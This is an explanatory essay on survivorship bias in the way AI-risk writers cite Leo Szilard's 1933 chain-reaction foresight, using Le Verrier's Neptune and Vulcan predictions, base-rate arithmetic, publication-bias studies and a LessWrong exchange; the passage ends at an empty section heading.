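# Survivorship bias in citing technology forecasters who turned out to be right

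## What is the complaint about citing Szilard?

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a group by the members that are still visible because they succeeded. An investor makes this error by averaging the returns of the funds that still trade today, because the funds that lost their clients' money have closed and are left out of the average. In technology forecasting, people remember the few forecasters who got something big right from books and speeches, while the many who were just as confident but wrong are forgotten. A reader who knows only the famous names will therefore think the future is easier to foresee than it is. One of those names is Leo Szilard (1898–1964), a Hungarian-born physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered nuclear fission. People who warn about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) cite him to show that a person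 can foresee a dangerous technology by reasoning alone, and their critics answer that they picked him because he was right.

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Szilard, who had fled Nazi Germany for London, read a report of the speech in The Times. According to Hargittai's *Leo Szilard*, he was waiting at the traffic lights by Russell Square when he thought of a way to get that power. If some element absorbed one neutron, split and gave off two, those two could split two more nuclei, and so on through a large enough lump of the material. In 1934 he filed for a patent on the idea, which he assigned to the British Admiralty. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found chemical evidence that neutrons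 had split uranium nuclei, and in 1939 teams in Paris and New York showed that the splitting releases further neutrons. Szilard joined the American bomb project, and in August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

At the traffic lights, Szilard did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction, or whether any would, but he had an argument that a physicist can work out without a laboratory. Rutherford's contemporaries split nuclei by firing charged particles at them. Nuclei repel these particles, so nearly all of them miss, and the experiment uses far more energy than it releases. A neutron has no charge, so the nucleus does not repel it. If each splitting yields two neutrons, the number doubles at every step, and after about eighty doublings it reaches 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

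An *a priori technology forecast* predicts a technology that does not yet exist, using theory and argument rather than a trend or a prototype. Szilard's prediction of a nuclear chain reaction was one, whereas an engineer who extends a ten-year chart of battery prices by another year is forecasting from a trend. Much of what people say about AI systems far more capable than humans is also a priori forecasting, since nobody has such a system to examine, and this is why Szilard is an appealing example to cite.

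### Szilard in the argument about AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, used the Szilard story in 2014 against the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had suggested that the worrying kind of AI was centuries away. Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that the time between an authority's verdict of "impossible" and the insight that overturns it is sometimes measured "not in centuries, as Rod Brooks suggests, but in hours". He added that none of this proved AI would end the world, and that he did not think he needed a proof, only a convincing argument that the chance was more than infinitesimal. He put the practical moral more bluntly in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, as quoted on Human Journey's page about the book: "Betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy, particularly when our future is at stake." In an article drawn from the same book, *Many Experts Say We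 Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell applied the thought to AI researchers who had declared superhuman machines probably impossible, and complained that they had offered no argument for it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of AI catastrophe, has relied on the example of experts who failed to foresee the atomic bomb. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), his essay, cites Wilbur Wright and the physicist Enrico Fermi. Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later he helped build the first aeroplane. Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but he oversaw the first one in 1942. Yudkowsky also compares Rutherford's "moonshine" remark with the complaint of AI engineers that outsiders do not appreciate how hard their work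 is. He concludes that people at the front of a field often feel that a breakthrough is decades off right up to the point where they make it, so the feeling is weak evidence of when it will happen.

*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is mainly about Szilard. It describes how another physicist, Isidor Rabi, took the idea of a chain reaction to Fermi, who replied "Nuts!" and, when pressed, put the chance at 10 percent. Rabi objected that 10 percent is not remote when the outcome might kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a person can sometimes realise that a technology is possible and so know before others that "the world is set for some sort of drastic change", and that even a great expert's first intuitions are a poor guide to such changes. They return to the episode in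 *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, where they stress that Fermi, Szilard and their team had worked out the rules of the reactor before they switched it on.

The complaint applies most strongly to the first moral in the 2025 companion. That moral is a claim about what foresight can do, and readers will naturally take it as encouragement to trust a particular present-day forecast. Russell's point in 2014 was more modest. He was warning against the word "never", and a single good counterexample goes some way towards supporting that warning.

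Writers on AI still have this habit. *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (Garton Ash, 2026) makes the atomic comparison in its title, and writers now also appeal to the proven foresight of living forecasters. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) gives several reasons to take predictions of imminent superintelligence seriously, one of which is that people with "impressive forecasting records" do. That is a better reason than an anecdote if someone has counted all of those people's forecasts, but much the same sort of reason if the record includes only the forecasts that made them famous.

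### Cowen's demand

The economist Tyler Cowen asked how good past thinkers had been at predicting the future, and told his readers not just to "select on those who are famous because they got some big things right". Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, quotes this in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* as a common reaction to his argument that AI could make this the most important century in history. He explains that a sceptic may be unable to find the flaw in an argument about the long-run future and still not believe it, because they think people are bad at saying anything meaningful about the subject.

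This is a serious position, and it does not require the sceptic to win the argument about AI on its merits. Plausible arguments about things nobody has yet built are easy to make. If most of them have failed, a reader who cannot tell the good ones from the bad is right to discount the next one, however well it reads. The question is then how often such arguments have succeeded. Szilard does not help answer it, because he is exactly the sort of person Cowen asked people to leave out. Karnofsky accepted Cowen's terms and commissioned a count of predictions by three science fiction writers, whom he chose because their fame rested on their stories.

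In his sentence, Cowen complains about how people choose the example. A second complaint, about what they leave out, follows directly from the first. People often add a third, about how a success changes in the retelling.

**The example was chosen by its outcome.** *Selection on the outcome* means choosing which forecasts to look at by whether they came true or failed. People tell the Szilard story because of Hiroshima, not because anyone in 1933 had picked him out as a technology forecaster worth watching. Suppose uranium nuclei had turned out to give off, on average, less than one new neutron each time they split, and no other element had done better. Szilard's reasoning at the traffic lights would have been the same, and just as clever, but nobody would now cite it in an argument about AI. The anecdote survives in large part because of the properties of uranium, so it is weak evidence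 about how reliably people foresee technologies by thinking.

The people who tell this story also chose Rutherford with hindsight, because he was wrong. Senior scientists dismiss many schemes, and when a scheme really is moonshine, nobody retells the dismissal. A reader who sees only Rutherford, Fermi and Wilbur Wright will conclude that expert doubt is worth very little, because they never see the cases in which it was correct. Yudkowsky partly concedes this in the 2017 essay, where he notes that people also said flight was decades away when it really was.

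The 2025 companion shows how easily knowing the outcome can affect how people judge the reasoning. Some readers had defended Fermi by suggesting reasons he might have had for doubt, such as the fact that the Earth had never exploded in a runaway reaction. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Fermi was wrong, and that such defences show how easily people find plausible arguments against true things. They also give a physical reason why that particular argument is weak, which is that engineers can arrange atoms in ways nature has not. But the chain reaction's success does not by itself show that Fermi was wrong to give it a 10 percent chance. Someone who gives 10 percent to each of ten bold ideas should expect one of them to work, so judging whether Fermi was too dismissive would require seeing how other ideas he gave similar odds turned out.

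**The failed forecasts are missing.** The sceptic wants to know the *base rate*, the share of all forecasts of a given kind that come true. If engineers published 100 forecasts in 1960 and 40 of them had come true by 2000, the base rate for that set would be 40 percent. Szilard is one success, and citing him doesn't show how many similar forecasts were made. The other forecasters are hard to find, and the literature that cites him contains no search for them. Yudkowsky's essay is again typical. It gives names and dates for the doubters who were wrong and, in Fermi's case, a percentage. The enthusiasts who wrongly announced that great changes were about to happen appear only as a type, "Excited Futurists", whose existence Yudkowsky says he expects. He adds that if anyone in that crowd had been calling the dates correctly, "good luck noticing them amid all the noise". That remark is hard to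 reconcile with using Szilard as a model. If his contemporaries could not have told him from the rest of the crowd, it isn't obvious what people now should learn from him, since they also have many forecasters to choose from.

It is also hard to say which failed forecasts should be counted against Szilard's success. A forecast's *reference class* is the set of forecasts one groups it with to apply a base rate. Szilard's idea could be grouped with every claim made before 1939 that atomic power was on its way, with mechanisms that trained physicists proposed and that broke no known law, or with everything Szilard himself predicted. These three classes would very likely give different base rates. Someone who admires Szilard will want the narrow class of careful experts with a definite mechanism, and there is a case for it, because a worked-out mechanism surely gives a forecast some support.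 But if the admirer draws the boundary after seeing who was right, "careful" tends to mean "correct", and the forecasts have been selected for success a second time.

**Retellings may have made the success look neater than it was.** *Hindsight bias* is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to think it was more foreseeable than it was, and many of the people who pass a story on share it. The traffic-light scene comes from Szilard's own recollections, which he recorded long after the war. He dated it only to August, September or October 1933. The usual date of 12 September, the day after Rutherford's speech, comes from the historian Richard Rhodes, and Russell's "hours" depends on it. Accounts of Rutherford's words vary too. In one version he dismisses atomic power only "with the means at present at our disposal", which was reasonable in 1933. In another he doubts that anyone will ever control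 atomic energy to commercial advantage, which was a mistake. Retellings rarely mention the difference. In Yudkowsky's essay, Rutherford rejects net energy from "atomic fission", a process nobody would discover for another five years.

Memory can also make the clash between Rutherford and Szilard more direct than it is in Szilard's own recollections. Edward Teller, the physicist who later championed the hydrogen bomb, recalled in an interview for Web of Stories a lecture in which Rutherford spent twenty minutes or more calling believers in nuclear energy complete fools. Teller said he then realised that the fool in question was Szilard. Szilard put the events in the reverse order, saying he had the idea because he had read the speech. Teller may have been thinking of a later lecture, and he admitted he could not say whether he had heard it before or after his own talk with Szilard.

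The last of the three complaints does the least damage to the Szilard case. Whatever the patent got wrong, it dates from 1934, so nobody can say that he invented his foresight after Hiroshima. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, is on Szilard's side of the argument, and it commissioned the researcher Katja Grace to check whether the basic story was true. MIRI's *New report* (2015) lists her conclusions. She credited Szilard with several important and successful predictions, including that a chain reaction was possible and could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than any existing one. She was less sure about the familiar account that he gave the patent to the Admiralty to keep the idea secret. He may have wanted the military to notice it.

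## What can one correct anticipation prove?

Suppose Grace is right that Szilard really did foresee the chain reaction. People who cite him may still be making any of four claims, and they often slide from one to another:

- A person can sometimes foresee a technology by reasoning, before any experiment shows that it will work.
- People who reason in this way are often right.
- Careful people at the time could have told the good forecasts from the bad ones.
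- A particular forecast that someone defends by argument today is a good one.

Szilard's case proves that such foresight sometimes happens. Each of the other claims needs a further premise that his case can't supply.

### A counterexample to "never"

In 1933 Szilard reasoned from the properties of the neutron to an energy source that nobody had built, and in 1942 Fermi's team built one that worked by the mechanism Szilard had described. If both claims are true, at least one person has foreseen a technology by argument, and anyone who says that nobody can is mistaken. This is an *existence proof*, a single case that shows something can happen but not how often.

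An existence proof is valid no matter how someone found the example. A four-leaf clover proves that clovers can have four leaves, even if the person holding it searched ten thousand plants and threw the rest away.

Selection matters when judging whether a correct forecast is a genuine case of foresight. If thousands of people announce future inventions more or less at random, a few will be right by luck, and collecting those few afterwards does not reveal any foresight. Telling luck from foresight requires looking at the reasoning. Szilard's holds up fairly well, because reactors and bombs depend on the mechanism he worked out. Someone who had merely announced in 1933 that atoms would light cities by 1960 would also have been right, but that would be no evidence that reasoning had produced the forecast.

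Few serious sceptics say "never", however. Cowen could accept that Szilard was right and still ask how well past thinkers did overall. The counterexample works against people who call a technology impossible or too remote to be worth thinking about, and Russell used it in roughly this way in 2014.

### The missing premises

The claim that people who reason this way are often right follows from Szilard's example only if he was typical of them, and nobody who tells the story has shown that he was. He would have been right, and would be the one people remember, whether half of all such forecasts come true or only one in five hundred does.

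Philosophers of science have long disputed a similar inference. Scientific realists hold that the best current theories are at least roughly true, and one of their main arguments is that the success of those theories would otherwise be a miracle. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, object that this "no-miracles argument" ignores the base rate of true theories among all the candidates. They compare it to a medical test. If one person in 1,000 has a disease, and the test catches every case but also flags 5 percent of healthy people, about 51 people in 1,000 will test positive and only one of them will be ill. They add that realists cannot avoid the problem by pointing to the theories of mature sciences, because scientists chose those theories largely for their success. Szilard's story was likewise preserved largely because he turned out to be right.

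The claim that people could have recognised the good forecasts at the time needs a different premise, that the good ones had some mark which the bad ones lacked and which contemporaries could see. The usual telling of the Szilard story undermines that premise, since much of its drama comes from Fermi dismissing the idea. If one of the best nuclear physicists alive could not pick out the correct forecast, a modern reader with far less knowledge has little reason to expect to do better. An admirer of Szilard can answer that Fermi judged too quickly, but then has to say what a more careful judge would have looked at.

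Someone who cites Szilard to support a present-day forecast must assume that it resembles his in whatever made his correct. People often point to scoffing experts and enormous stakes, but plenty of failed forecasts share those. A better resemblance would be a definite mechanism based on measured quantities, with the remaining unknowns stated openly. But a reader who has checked a forecast for these features has already evaluated it, so citing Szilard adds very little.

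Magnus and Callender raise a similar dilemma for realists. If realists have independent grounds for thinking a theory true, they do not need the argument from its success. Otherwise, they must assume that a good share of current theories are true, which is the point in dispute. Likewise, readers do not need the example of Szilard if they can check a forecast themselves. If they cannot, they need to know how often such forecasts succeed, and a single success does not show that.

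### Le Verrier's two planets

The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice used an unexplained motion to predict an unseen planet. He was right in 1846 and wrong in 1859.

The first puzzle was that Uranus, by 1845, was about two arcminutes from where the best tables put it (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). Le Verrier recalculated the pull of Jupiter and Saturn and cut the largest error to about 20 arcseconds, a third of an arcminute, which he still thought was far too much. Krajnović (2016), in *The contrivance of Neptune*, lists the explanations astronomers had proposed: bad old observations, a collision with a comet, a medium that slowed the planet, a massive moon, a failure of Newton's law of gravity at great distances, and an unknown planet. The data ruled out most of these, and Le Verrier never doubted Newton. He wrote in 1846, in a passage quoted in *Des premiers travaux de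 Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017), that the only hypothesis left to try was a body acting continuously on Uranus.

He then assumed that the planet lay in the same plane as the others and about twice as far from the Sun as Uranus, following a numerical pattern in the planets' distances that had no physical theory behind it. He looked for the orbit and mass that best accounted for the errors, and reduced them to less than 3.4 arcseconds. On the night of 23 September 1846, Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest pointed the Berlin telescope where he had told them to and found Neptune. *Le Verrier et l'astronomie des invisibles* (2022), a history from IMCCE, the Paris institute of celestial mechanics, puts the planet 52 arcminutes from the predicted spot, less than two widths of the full Moon.

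Much of the rest of the prediction was wrong. Le Verrier put the planet at an average of 36 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, but the true figure is 30. He also estimated its mass at about twice the true value and its orbit as markedly elongated, when it is almost circular. In 1847 the Harvard mathematician Benjamin Peirce concluded that Neptune was not the planet of the calculations and that Galle's discovery was a "happy accident". His conclusion outraged many astronomers, though Carl Friedrich Gauss respected his position (Kent, 2011, *The curious aftermath of Neptune's discovery*).

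Peirce asked whether the hit was genuine, and it mostly was. Neptune disturbs Uranus most when Uranus overtakes it, which happened in 1821–22, in the middle of the period with good observations. The data therefore fixed the planet's direction in those decades quite tightly, but a heavier planet farther away could have much the same effect as a lighter one closer in. Le Verrier's errors in mass, distance and shape of orbit largely cancelled one another while the planet was in that part of its path. He was lucky in the timing, because his predicted orbit departs quickly from Neptune's elsewhere, but the data did support his claim that an unseen planet lay in roughly that direction. The discovery of Pluto in 1930 was closer to an outright accident. It came from a search Percival Lowell had begun for a planet disturbing the outer solar system, and Pluto later proved far too light to have caused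 any such disturbance.

Le Verrier next turned to Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slowly around its orbit, and the pull of the known planets accounts for most of the movement. According to PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't*, he found an unexplained remainder of 38 arcseconds per century, close to the modern value of 43, and other astronomers did not doubt his work. On 12 September 1859, according to MacTutor's *12th September*, he told the Academy of Sciences that the cause was either an undiscovered planet inside Mercury's orbit or a belt of asteroids too close to the Sun to be visible. An amateur astronomer reported seeing the planet, and the press named it Vulcan, but it does not exist. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained the remainder with a new theory of gravity.

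Set out as steps, the two arguments are the same:

1. A planet departs from its calculated path by a measured amount.
2. The pull of the known bodies does not explain the departure.
3. Newton's law of gravity is accurate in that part of the solar system.
4. So some unseen body, or group of bodies, is pulling on the planet.

The assumption about Newton's law was accurate enough for Uranus but not for Mercury. The web simulation *The Mercury Puzzle* attributes the different outcomes to "physics, not methodology", because the effects Einstein described are tiny in the outer solar system but noticeable close to the Sun. No astronomer in 1859 could have found this flaw by reading Le Verrier's calculations more carefully.

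Astronomers had better reason to trust Newton's law in 1859 than in 1846. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes predictivism, the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if the theory was fitted to it afterwards. On that view, Neptune was excellent evidence for Newton's law, and so for the assumption that failed at Mercury. MacTutor, the history of mathematics archive at St Andrews, notes that Le Verrier's reputation and earlier success also made his new explanation seem somewhat trustworthy.

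A careful reader could have noticed that Le Verrier's 1846 prediction was easier to test than his 1859 hypothesis. In 1846 he gave a planet's position and the size of its disc, so two men with a telescope could check the prediction in a night. In 1859 he allowed for an invisible belt as an alternative to a planet, so his hypothesis could survive any number of failed searches for a planet. That was a reason to have less confidence in the hypothesis, but hardly a reason to predict that Newton's law would fail.

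### Judging the argument or judging its class

An obvious reply to counting hits and misses is that readers should judge an argument by its content. Nobody rejects a proof in geometry because most attempted proofs fail. Magnus and Callender insist on base rates, but they accept this point for particular cases. They distinguish "wholesale" arguments, about all or most successful theories at once, from "retail" arguments about one kind of thing. Physicists in the early twentieth century settled the existence of atoms with a retail argument. They relied on a theory of how tiny particles jitter in liquid and experiments that supported it, not on a claim that most theories about atoms turn out to be true. In the medical example, a doctor who can see the pathogen under a microscope no longer has to rely on how common the disease is.

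Some philosophers deny that even the wholesale argument commits the base rate fallacy. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, replies that the charge assumes someone has drawn a theory at random from a population, which realists do not do. *The 'No Miracles Argument' Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) also defends the realists. By contrast, Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, finds a leading defence inadequate and thinks a purely probabilistic version of the argument is unlikely to succeed. If Henderson is right, her point should help a reader who has studied one forecast closely, since that reader did not choose it at random. It does not help someone who cites Szilard to show that such forecasts are often right, because a hand-picked case is an even worse guide to a rate than a single random one.

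Anyone who relies on a base rate must also choose a reference class, and the case of Vulcan shows that this choice can change the forecast. In *Closing the Loop*, a study of how astronomers tested Newton's theory, Smith finds that Mercury's was the only widely recognised discrepancy in three centuries that proved Newtonian gravity wrong. An astronomer in 1859 who asked how often such discrepancies had a cause consistent with Newton would therefore have backed Le Verrier. But Smith also points out that Neptune is the only new planet found from such a discrepancy. More often the cause was an overlooked detail of known bodies, as when Pierre-Simon Laplace traced a 900-year fluctuation in the motions of Jupiter and Saturn to the shape and alignment of their orbits. Counting only the cases where the cause was a new planet would have made the astronomer much more doubtful about Vulcan.

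The class can also be defined to include stars. Friedrich Bessel inferred from small irregularities in the motion of Sirius and Procyon that each star had an unseen companion, and observers later confirmed both. In 2022, IMCCE placed Neptune and these companions in the same tradition as Vulcan and the ninth planet that two astronomers proposed in 2016, which nobody had yet observed. It asked whether there is a "Neptune syndrome".

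Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that this difficulty affects every account of probability informative enough to guide belief, including those that do not define probability as a frequency. People who assign probabilities by judgement therefore face it too. *By what metric do you judge a reference class*, a forum question, includes the complaint that one can almost always choose a class to get the result one wants. A sceptic who dismisses a forecast because "predictions of doom always fail" has also chosen a reference class, and ought to defend that choice.

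Even so, Vulcan is a strong reason to count how often similar arguments have failed. People who judge an argument by its contents can allow only for the weaknesses they see. Le Verrier's colleagues accepted his figures and shared his trust in Newton, and the mistake was in what they all took for granted. Such mistakes show up in the record of similar arguments that experts accepted and that turned out to be wrong, so a reader who finds no flaw in an argument still has to check that record.

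The details of a forecast can override the base rate when someone has tested them in a way that could have proved them false. Szilard's 1933 argument left open whether any element would sustain a chain reaction, so a sensible reader might have admired it and still doubted that the reaction would ever produce power. After experimenters found in 1939 that uranium gives off additional neutrons when it splits, how often bold physicists are right mattered much less, because experimenters could measure how many neutrons came off and how many the surrounding material absorbed.

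An argument can also be worth testing before it is worth believing. Magnus and Callender note that even their misleading medical test is useful, because doctors who have a better but more expensive test need to give it only to the 51 people who test positive, instead of all 1,000. Similarly, the chance of finding a planet was worth a few nights at a telescope. An argument is harder to test when the only decisive way is to build the technology and see what happens.

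Judging the details of a forecast takes expertise, and experts do not always succeed. George Airy, Britain's Astronomer Royal, judged Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune well. In June 1846 he asked Le Verrier whether the proposed planet would also explain an error that Airy had found in Uranus's distance from the Sun. Le Verrier replied promptly and convincingly, and by the end of July Airy had persuaded the Cambridge observatory to start searching. Months earlier, Airy had put the same question to John Couch Adams, a young English mathematician with a similar prediction, who did not reply. This is good evidence that an expert can sometimes recognise a sound forecast before the outcome is known. But Krajnović also reports that Johann Encke, the director in Berlin, did not think much of Le Verrier's theory before the letter to Galle arrived. On atomic energy, the Nobel laureate physicist Robert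 Millikan argued from physics and reached the wrong conclusion.

Most readers are in a weaker position than Airy. They could not have checked Le Verrier's work on Neptune, which fills about 1,300 manuscript pages, and would have had to go by his reputation and by whether other astronomers had found mistakes. Both would have led them to expect Vulcan in 1859. Magnus and Callender doubt that whatever the good arguments have in common would be simple enough to serve as a useful guide. Without such a guide, a reader who cannot follow the details has to give more weight to how similar arguments have fared, including those that experts examined and accepted.

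## How does remembering the successes distort the record?

Most readers who want to know how similar arguments have fared start with the cases they remember, and hits are easier to remember than misses. Simple arithmetic shows how misleading such a record can be and what it would take to correct it.

### One hit among 200 forecasters

Suppose 200 people each forecast a different bold invention, and each has a 2 percent chance of being right by luck. Each will be wrong with probability 0.98, so the chance that all of them are wrong is 0.98 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 0.018. The chance that at least one is right is therefore

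1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

On average four of the 200 will be right, and people may go on telling their stories for decades.

Now suppose that the 200 have real skill, and that each has a 20 percent chance of being right. The probability of at least one hit is then nearly 100 percent, compared with 98 percent if they have only luck. Someone who knows only that there was a hit has therefore learned almost nothing about whether the group was lucky or skilled. If they first thought luck and skill equally likely, they should now put the chance of skill at 50.4 percent.

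A correct forecast is stronger evidence of skill if someone picked the forecaster by lot before the results were in. The chance of picking one who turned out to be right was 20 percent with skill and 2 percent with luck, so the hit favours skill by ten to one, and the undecided person should move to 91 percent confidence in skill. The forecaster and the forecast could be the same in both cases, with the only difference being how the observer came across them.

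Between these extremes, the strength of the evidence depends on how many forecasters were in the running:

| Forecasters in the running | Chance of at least one hit, at 2 percent each | Chance of at least one hit, at 20 percent each | How strongly a hit favours skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 20% | 10 to 1 |
| 10 | 18% | 89% | 4.9 to 1 |
| 50 | 64% | over 99.9% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 200 | 98% | over 99.9% | 1.02 to 1 |

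People who cite Szilard do not say how many others in the 1930s made forecasts like his. His success is fairly good evidence that such forecasters had skill if there were only a handful of them, but almost none if there were hundreds.

The table also assumes that the forecasts succeed or fail independently. When many people repeat the same prediction, there are fewer chances of a lucky hit than the number of forecasters suggests. If the 200 people had only 20 ideas between them, with ten people sharing each idea, the chance of at least one lucky hit would drop to 33 percent, and a hit would favour skill by about three to one.

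With a full count of hits and misses, it would be easy to distinguish luck from skill, since a group of 200 guessers averages 4 hits and a group of 200 skilled forecasters averages 40. Researchers have studied the separate question of whether people who correctly predicted extreme events deserve more trust next time.

### Forgotten misses

People usually remember some misses too, so the record they remember can look like a fair sample. Suppose forecasters make 1,000 forecasts and 100 come true. If people remember 90 percent of the hits and 5 percent of the misses, they remember 90 hits and 45 misses. Two-thirds of the forecasts they remember came true, compared with 10 percent of all the forecasts.

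Let *h* be the true hit rate, *a* the share of hits that people remember and *b* the share of misses that they remember. Then

remembered hit rate = *ha* / (*ha* + (1 − *h*)*b*)

The formula is simpler in odds, the number of hits for each miss:

remembered odds = true odds × (*a* / *b*)

In the example the true odds are 1 to 9 and *a*/*b* is 18, so the remembered odds are 2 to 1. For given true odds, the remembered odds depend only on the ratio *a*/*b*. If people remembered 9 percent of the hits and 0.5 percent of the misses, they would remember a tenth as many cases, but two-thirds of them would still be hits.

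Dividing the remembered odds by *a*/*b* undoes the distortion. Two divided by 18 gives odds of one-ninth, which correspond to the original hit rate of 10 percent. Counting each remembered miss as 20 forecasts (1/0.05) and each remembered hit as 1.11 (1/0.9) gives the same answer, because it restores the original 900 misses and 100 hits.

Statisticians use this kind of weighting to correct for journals' preference for striking results. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026), for example, multiplies the weight of studies that lack a statistically significant positive result by the ratio of the two publication rates. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) estimates publication rates either from systematic replications or from collections of studies on one question. Without such estimates, researchers have to assume a rate and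 check how much the answer depends on it. *Adjusting for publication bias in meta-analysis via inverse probability weighting* (2021) notes that two earlier attempts had to do this.

Antidepressant trials are a rare case in which researchers could compare the published record with the full one, because drug companies must report their trials to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) whatever the result. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials with what journals had published. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were not published, 3 were published with those results, and 11 were published in a way that conveyed a positive result. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94 percent of the trials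 had succeeded, while the FDA's figure was 51 percent.

The missing trials alone would have raised the apparent success rate from 51 to 73 percent. The rest of the distortion came from failures that looked like successes in print, which dividing by *a*/*b* cannot correct. Forecasting has the same problem, because an admirer can read a vague miss as a hit. Selection can also change over time. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in an update with the same title, found that journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials of newer antidepressants and 7 of the 15 negative ones, a much larger share of the negative trials than before.

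Technology forecasts don't have to be registered anywhere, so estimates of how often people remember the correct and incorrect ones are mostly guesswork. Psychologists have measured something similar in the laboratory. In *Psychological factors in precognitive dream experiences*, Watt, Ashley and colleagues (2014) gave 85 people what they presented as a student's diary, containing eight dreams that could be read as predictions. Later events in the diary matched four of the dreams and contradicted the other four. After playing a word game for five minutes, the readers recalled an average of 2.09 of the four hits and 0.86 of the four misses. Hits therefore made up 71 percent of the dreams they recalled, compared with half of those in the diary. Readers who believed in the paranormal were no more selective than those who did not.

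The ratio in that experiment is about 2.4, which would turn a true hit rate of 10 percent into a remembered 21 percent. This is much lower than the invented ratio of 18, but it measures one person's memory after a few minutes. When selection happens in stages, the ratios multiply. If newspaper readers, then historians, then popular writers each kept hits 2.4 times as readily as misses, the combined ratio would be about 14. Misses in the diary were also unusually easy to notice, because an event contradicted the dream. When an invention fails to appear, people often have no particular day on which to notice.

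People do not seem to correct for selection even when they know that someone has picked the examples. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed some participants five college graduates who had founded billion-dollar companies, and showed others five dropouts who had founded the same companies. The participants then bet on whether an unnamed graduate or an unnamed dropout, from a representative database, was more likely to have founded such a company. Of those who had seen graduates, 87 percent bet on the graduate, compared with 32 percent of those who had seen dropouts and 47 percent of those who had seen no examples. The analysis included only the 1,317 people who passed checks on their understanding, and those who saw founders had to recognise that the researchers had chosen them for being graduates or dropouts. Most people in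 every group said they were at least fairly confident.

### Is a list of known cases meaningless?

In July 2013 two writers on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how much such selection matters. Jonah Sinick's *Can we know what to do about AI?* (JonahS, 2013) listed thirteen possible cases of people who had predicted something ten or more years ahead and acted on it. The list included Szilard's attempts to keep his patent secret from Germany. It was part of a project for MIRI on whether anyone can usefully prepare for AI that far ahead.

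Carl Shulman, who also writes about risks from AI, objected that many of the cases were known because of their prescience or impact. He called the ratio of success to failure in the list "almost meaningless", though he thought systematic differences between the successes and the failures could be interesting. Sinick answered that "meaningless" was too strong and that Shulman seemed to be assuming "a very strong selection effect". He asked which effect Shulman had in mind, and added that the project was not simply counting successes and failures. Shulman later clarified that he had meant only that nobody could treat the cases as a fair sample, and that he was not accusing Sinick of planning to do so.

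Neither of them gave a figure, but the formula shows what each would need. Here is the true hit rate behind two possible lists, for different strengths of selection:

| How many times more readily people remember hits (*a*/*b*) | True hit rate if half the list are hits | True hit rate if 80 percent of the list are hits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 25% | 57% |
| 18 | 5% | 18% |
| 100 | 1% | 4% |

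Shulman's claim requires only that nobody knows how strong the selection is. If people could be anywhere from 1 to 100 times as likely to remember a hit as a miss, a list that is half hits is compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from 1 to 50 percent, and "almost meaningless" is a fair description. Sinick needs an upper limit on that ratio. If he could show that it is at most three, the same list would put the true rate between 25 and 50 percent, which would be worth knowing.

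Strong selection makes estimates from a short list unreliable even when its strength is known, because each remembered miss stands for many forgotten ones. If hits are 18 times as likely to be remembered as misses, a list of 12 hits and 1 miss implies a true hit rate of 40 percent. If one of those hits were actually a miss, which a researcher could easily overlook, the estimate would fall to 23 percent.

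Shulman therefore has the stronger argument about a list full of hits, but a list full of misses would tell a reader more. If people remember hits at least as readily as misses, the true success rate cannot be higher than the rate in the list, apart from chance. A list of famous forecasts in which only 20 percent came true would suggest a true rate of 20 percent or less, however strongly memory favored hits.

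Sinick could also have made more of Shulman's phrase "prescience or impact". Sinick's list included *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book on the consequences of unchecked growth, and China's one-child policy. Both would be well known whether or not the forecasts behind them were right, so *a*/*b* may be close to 1 for cases like these. But few people would have heard of Szilard's patent if the chain reaction had not worked. John Maxwell, another commenter, expected any such list to contain too many correct predictions, because correct predictions are associated with better-known issues.

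Shulman and Sinick agreed that comparing the successes with the failures was worthwhile, and selection need not distort that comparison. Researchers who study rare outcomes often collect many successes and a random sample of failures, then correct for the imbalance. Lifchits and colleagues mention this as a legitimate way to over-sample success. Suppose 60 percent of correct forecasts and 20 percent of failed ones included a definite physical mechanism. If people forgot 95 percent of the failures at random, about 20 percent of the remaining failures would still have a mechanism, so the comparison would still be valid.

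People probably don't forget failed forecasts at random, because ridiculous predictions make better anecdotes than careful ones that turned out wrong. If people mostly forget the careful failures, failed forecasts will seem to have specified a definite mechanism less often than they did, and specifying one will look like a better sign of success than it is. The claim that Szilard's careful reasoning set him apart from failed forecasters is therefore hard to test, since the failures needed to test it are the hardest to find.

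### Knowing how it turned out

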